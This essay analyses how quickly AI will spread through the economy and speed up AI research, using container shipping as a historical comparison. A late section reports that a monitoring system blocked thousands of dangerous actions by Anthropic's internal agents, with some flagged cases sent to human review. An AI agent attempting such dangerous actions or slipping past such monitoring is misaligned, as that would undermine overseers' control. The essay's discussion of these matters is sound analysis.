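Suppose AI can do steps that make up 50% of costs, and running them as one chain removes hand-offs and checks that make up another 20% (both figures are invented). If the elasticity of substitution between steps (σ) is 0.3 and no workers move to the remaining steps, removing the hand-offs and checks raises the output gain from 35% to 68%. New firms should find it easier than old ones to combine steps this way because they have no existing steps to defend. Similarly, AI raised output more in new code repositories than in old ones.

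Some steps will be hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor thinks that machines will soon do whichever of these tasks the economy needs, and that things like energy will limit growth after 2030.

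## Could AI get past these obstacles faster, and what would that mean for takeoff?

People overcame every obstacle that slowed the container, and it took them years. An AI system that writes software, plans projects and works through the night might overcome similar obstacles sooner, including some that slow its own adoption. People who expect a slow economic takeoff and people who expect a fast one disagree mainly about how much sooner.

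### Why deployment might stay slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They call AI "normal" because they expect people and institutions to set the pace at which it changes society, as they did with electricity and the internet. They don't mean that its effects will be minor.

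They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method or train a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to suit them.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that developers have learned what they can from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing. It can do that only where people already use it, so slow adoption slows improvement. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. The slides also report that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which raises labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Those numbers imply that AI saves a quarter of each hour in which people use it (3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%). The figures predate the surge in business use in early 2026, so the share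 of hours is probably higher now.

Organizations can take the longest to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain. The newsletter also argues that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the theory, because it is about deployment. This position is consistent, but it means that only data on use can test the theory, and those data arrive late.

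The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion in early 2025, on the blog Marginal Revolution and in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Government, health care, education and nonprofit organizations make up about half of the American economy, and they rarely go out of business for ignoring a better method. Cowen thought replacing the laggards would take about 30 years and that AI would raise annual growth by roughly half a percentage point. That is close to the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

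Slow sectors also take up more of the economy as the others speed up, which economists call cost disease. Suppose people spend $50 on goods that AI makes cheaper and $50 on services that it doesn't. If the goods become ten times cheaper and people buy twice as many, spending on them falls to $10 out of a total of $60. The next tenfold improvement affects only a sixth of what people spend. Cowen adds that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, the time regulators take to approve them would hold back medicine far more than it does today.

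A large survey of AI researchers is poor evidence for an even longer lag in deployment. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labor only in 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report these dates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and interpret the second as covering economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation and told respondents not to think about adoption. The 69-year gap therefore mostly reflects how the questions were worded.

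### Why it might be fast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that deployment takes time but expects the delay to be short. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would probably exist within one to three years. He expected trillions of dollars in revenue one or two years after that, or at a stretch five.

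His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold in each of three years, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Container service in international trade grew by roughly a third a year during its rapid expansion after 1969. The comparison overstates AI's lead because revenue measures what customers spend, not what they gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on AI grew much faster than developers' output.

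Amodei's list of what slows customers down is much like Costa's, from legal and security checks to persuading managers further down. Startups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before a big food seller does. The product is the same and easy to install in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the organizations, which is good evidence for the slow side's mechanism. The length of the delay supports Amodei, though, because "many months" is much less than a decade.

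Patel was skeptical and called diffusion "cope", an excuse people give when a model can't do the job. Companies hire people all the time, although a new employee takes months to learn the business and may turn out badly. An AI system can read all the company's files in minutes, and a company can copy one that has already proved itself. Patel reasoned that if AI were as capable as an employee, companies would find it easier to bring in than a new hire.

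Patel's argument leaves out the arrangements that already make it easy to hire people. Employment law, references, insurance and job descriptions developed around human workers, just as piers, sheds and hiring halls developed around breakbulk cargo. A company that hires an accountant, for example, knows who is liable for a mistake. The argument is strongest for an AI system that can work on an ordinary computer and use the same accounts, procedures and supervisor as a remote worker, because most of these arrangements would apply to it.

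Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, went further in a 2025 podcast. A company that lacks the software to fit AI into its work can ask the AI to write that software. If people don't know that a model has learned to do something useful, the model can look at what they have been doing and tell them. On this view, AI can plan and debug much of its own deployment, and a shortage of computing infrastructure is a more likely cause of delay.

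The same podcast suggests that it is hard to judge how fast AI capabilities are advancing. One of the two researchers made a prediction that was meant to be bold: by the end of the decade, AI would have basically solved one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with direction from a human mathematician. By November 2026, Patel (2026) reported in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an AI system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The speed of deployment has not changed comparably.

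### What a better planner could have saved on the docks

AI's ability to plan its own deployment would speed its spread only if planning is the slow part. The history of container shipping allows a rough check, because capable people planned the container's spread too, and the records show what delayed them.

| Delay | Length | Would better planning have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign of a corner fitting that was too weak | About two years | Yes, since engineers could have calculated the loads earlier |
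| Approval to deepen Oakland's channel | Seven years | Hardly, since the port was waiting for a federal decision |
| Shared containers for small exporters | About 20 years | No, since a government computer model in the 1960s already covered where to put the warehouses |
| Subsidized American lines' refusal to order container ships | Eight years | Probably not, since they could see Sea-Land's ships leaving port within hours |
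| Ban on containers at Tilbury | Two years | No, since the dispute was about pay and conditions |

Only the corner fitting was mainly a calculation problem. In the other cases, people already knew roughly what to do but were held up by someone who had no reason to act or wanted to be paid first. An AI planner might have helped by showing the subsidized lines what they were losing, but McLean had already been showing them that for years.

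AI can do more of the work of deploying itself in an office, because much of that work is software. In a made-up example, a large company needs twelve months to roll out an AI system: five to connect its data and rewrite old programs, four for legal, security and budget approval, and three to train staff and change procedures. If AI does the software work in a tenth of the time and changes nothing else, the rollout takes seven and a half months. If AI also halves the other two parts by drafting the reviews and training materials, the rollout takes four months.

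Amodei's example of what remains is an old program that checks a company's code. It may need rewriting before an AI system can be useful, and the model can rewrite it, but somebody has to tell the model to do so. OpenAI also sends its own engineers to customers such as John Deere, which it would have little reason to do if the models could manage the installation alone. A September 2025 newsletter reported this, and later models have surely taken over some of the work.

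### Where AI differs from the container, and where it doesn't

Most offices have only old software and badly kept records to replace, not ships or piers, and AI can rewrite software. So far it has helped less with old code than with new, but an old program is a much smaller obstacle than a finger pier in Manhattan. The power grid is the exception, because AI can speed up the paperwork for a new transmission line but little else in its planning and construction.

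A container port needed other container ports to be useful, but a company that uses AI to answer its customers saves money even if no other company does. Copying a model also costs almost nothing, and an improved version reaches every customer on the same day. These differences should make AI's early spread much faster than the container's, and according to the available figures, they have. They matter less for gains that depend on several organizations. For example, a hospital that writes its bills with AI saves little if the insurer still takes a month to pay.

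Union contracts delayed the savings on the docks for years, but they cover too few American workers in software and finance to delay AI's savings there in the same way. Licensing could cause some of the same delay. Roughly one American worker in five holds an occupational license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a rule that a licensed person must sign a document effectively sets a staffing minimum. Lawyers and doctors have as much reason to defend such rules as longshoremen had to defend the eight-man gang.

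The best historical argument for AI spreading quickly is probably that newcomers can bypass organizations that are slow to change. Container shipping could grow through Oakland, Port Newark and Felixstowe without San Francisco, Manhattan and Tilbury modernizing first. Similarly, an accounting firm built around AI could take clients from older firms without persuading those firms to change. The Epoch researchers expect cheaper services to win customers who can't tell the difference, and investors to buy companies whose staff are already leaving the work to AI.

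Cowen's argument is strongest where customers can't bypass the existing provider. An exporter who disliked Tilbury could use another port, but a patient can't choose another drug regulator, and few families can move their children to a school that uses AI better. Providers whose customers can't leave can keep their old methods for as long as they are funded. This is true of much of government and education, and parts of health care, so the fast case is more convincing for software, finance and business services than for the economy as a whole.

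Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say many chief executives of AI companies hold the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove every downstream obstacle. They call this view technological determinism. The label doesn't fit the February interview, in which Amodei listed many of the same obstacles and disagreed mainly about how many years of delay they would cause. theahura, a blogger, argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can do. That can't be right, because the channel at Oakland took seven years to approve even though plenty of capable people were working on it.

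### AI research doesn't have to wait for customers

AI could improve quickly even if customers deploy it slowly, because the companies that develop it are also its most enthusiastic users. An AI laboratory doesn't need to pass another company's security review or win over a supplier. Its work is already digital, almost none of its researchers have a union contract, and it controls the computers. Matson had a similar advantage on its Hawaii route, where it ran its own terminals.

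Amodei told Patel in February that models already wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, but called this "a very weak criterion", since writing code is only part of an engineer's job. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic put the share for September above 90% and said each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures give little indication of how much faster the research goes.

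Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) tries to measure the research directly. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated in more than 90% of it.

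Claude grading Claude is a weakness, and the share of tasks doesn't account for their difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides an outside estimate. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

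The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But METR had no stake in a high number, and even the lowest estimate is faster than the old pace.

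A doubling of the research pace from 45 times as much code looks like the weak-link pattern that Demirer and colleagues found. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Amodei referred to, if a fraction f of the work can't be sped up, the whole can't go more than 1/f times faster. On METR's central numbers, AI alone accounts for 80% of the extra pace, which makes research about 1.8 times faster. So at most 1/1.8, or 56%, of the old research time can be work that AI doesn't speed up. If a third of the old time turns out to be unavoidable waiting for experiments to run, research can reach at most three times its old pace.

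### Patel, Erdil and the ceiling

In early 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

The change came mainly from mathematics. AI improved very fast on problems with checkable answers, and Patel thinks the results of AI research can be checked too. A researcher can measure whether a change to a model lowers its errors on text it hasn't seen, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep those that work. Mathematicians want new theories as well as proofs, but AI companies are happy with any method that works.

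Critics replied that the hard part is choosing what to measure, because a system can improve its score on a bad measure without getting more useful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) pointed to general measures, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also described a study, done with a Princeton student, of models' training on text from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and model-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without customers.

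That finding matters for Narayanan's claim that AI must learn by doing, because if researchers can make better training data in the laboratory, slow adoption won't deprive them of it. theahura suggests paying people to record themselves doing a job, which would also avoid the wait for adoption. Both methods probably work better for office tasks than for jobs like running a hospital ward, where much of what matters happens between people and nobody writes it down. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't do the work of a video editor. The forecast depends on narrow progress in AI research leading to general ability within about a year.

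Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees about the speed. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10% to 20%. In this feedback loop, AI systems repeatedly improve AI research on a fixed stock of computers until a decade of progress takes perhaps six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

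They disagree about whether experiments take up a fixed part of research time, which by Amdahl's law would limit how much AI can speed up research. A large training experiment needs a certain number of chips for a certain number of days. If better AI can't reduce that need, the limit holds until companies build more data centers. If it can, by choosing better experiments or learning as much from smaller ones, the limit rises as AI improves. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which slightly favors Kokotajlo's view, but a year is too short to test a feedback loop that takes many rounds.

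Erdil's forecast has moved quickly. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague thought artificial general intelligence would take another three decades, which points to about 2055. About a year and a half later, Erdil's median is 2040, 15 years sooner. The two forecasts aren't for quite the same target, and the revision doesn't show that 2040 is too late, but the speed of the change matters to anyone relying on the long estimates.

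### Revenue, power, chips and experiments

Slow adoption by customers can still hold back research by limiting how much AI companies can spend on computing. Amodei illustrated this with Anthropic's figures. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion at the start of 2026, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could then afford $1 trillion of computing a year, but it would have to order it one or two years ahead and commit to about five years, or $5 trillion. If it made that commitment and revenue grew only fivefold a year, revenue would reach $250 billion and the company would go bankrupt. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would not be enough to prevent this. Anthropic therefore buys enough computing to support hundreds of billions in revenue and accepts that it may not be able to serve everyone.

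Chips connect research with serving customers more directly, because the same chips can do either. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that about a third of the computing capacity coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used internal coding agents most heavily increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, according to Dwarkesh Patel's November essay.

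Slow deployment might therefore speed up research for a year or two, because a company that has already ordered its chips and finds fewer customers than expected can use the spare ones for experiments. After that, disappointed investors would pay for fewer data centers, and research would slow. If Patel is right and AI matches the best researchers by about 2028, the shortage of money might come too late to matter. If Erdil's date of 2040 is right, slow deployment could hold back AI research for most of the intervening years. Power shortages don't have this two-stage effect, because a late grid connection delays both research and service to customers.

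### Harms that need only one weak link

Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also make its risks arrive sooner, because damaging one link can stop the whole chain. A system that is superhuman at programming could let one person attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI has automated most of the work that banks and laboratories do.

Suppose a payment needs ten computer systems to work, and attackers have a 2% chance of breaking each one in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If AI raises the chance for each system to 5%, that rises to about 40%. By contrast, a bank would have to speed up most of the ten to make payments twice as fast. Ports worked this way too, as the ban at Tilbury showed.

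Attackers also face few of the obstacles that slow deployment for everyone else. They don't need approval from legal or compliance departments, they can start from scratch, and nobody has to retrain. Defenders usually work in organizations that adopt new tools slowly. If a hospital takes two years to approve AI security software, it goes without that protection for two years while attackers can already use AI.

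Jones's argument is strongest for hacking, where nearly every step is software, and weaker for attacks that need physical work. Making a dangerous virus, for example, takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so the attacker has weak links too. Breaking one link also stops a process only until somebody repairs it, which may take hours for a payment system and much longer for a power station.

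Narayanan and Kapoor reply that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it, so society has many places to intervene. But AI companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and the risk from that use doesn't depend on how quickly hospitals or insurers adopt AI. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and a monitoring system blocked about one action in 47,000 as dangerous, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

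### Time to adapt, or a gap that closes suddenly?

Slower deployment gives people time to change jobs, write rules and find faults while few depend on the system. That time helped a lot on the Pacific docks, where retirements could absorb most of the early job losses. Kapoor and colleagues want to use the time to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI's failures, and have started a research organization to do so.

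Container shipping also went through sudden changes after long delays. Shipping lines that had ignored the container for a decade rushed to order ships after 1966. The change was sharper for British dockworkers after the dock labor scheme ended in 1989, when redundancies that had been postponed for years happened within about three years. Dockworkers' employment held up about as well as that of similar workers, but they were a small group in a much larger labor market.

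The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is probably growing now. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, a company two years behind today is missing as much progress as one four years behind at the old rate. The gap could close quickly if a model became reliable enough to install itself in an ordinary office with little supervision. The simultaneous jump in ChatGPT Enterprise use in early 2026 may be a small example.

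Even then, the new users would need chips. If AI companies had been using their spare capacity for research, they would have to reassign it to customers or build more. New data centers have to wait for a grid connection, so a sudden jump in demand would lead to higher prices and a waiting list. The power shortage would soften the shock to employment. But the customers who could pay most would be served first, so a few large firms and governments would get the new abilities before everybody else.

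Narayanan has become more open to a sudden change. In September 2025 the newsletter argued that AI systems improving themselves wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the technology, and that researchers were nowhere near building such systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the theory holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and the container record supports him.

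The extra time from slow deployment therefore helps an insurance clerk or a school district, because the changes they face would come through the slow channels. It helps much less with hacking or with the AI companies' own agents, because neither depends on customers adopting AI. If AI companies keep improving their models at the present rate while hospitals and utilities take years to install better defenses, deploying AI faster in cybersecurity would be safer than waiting.
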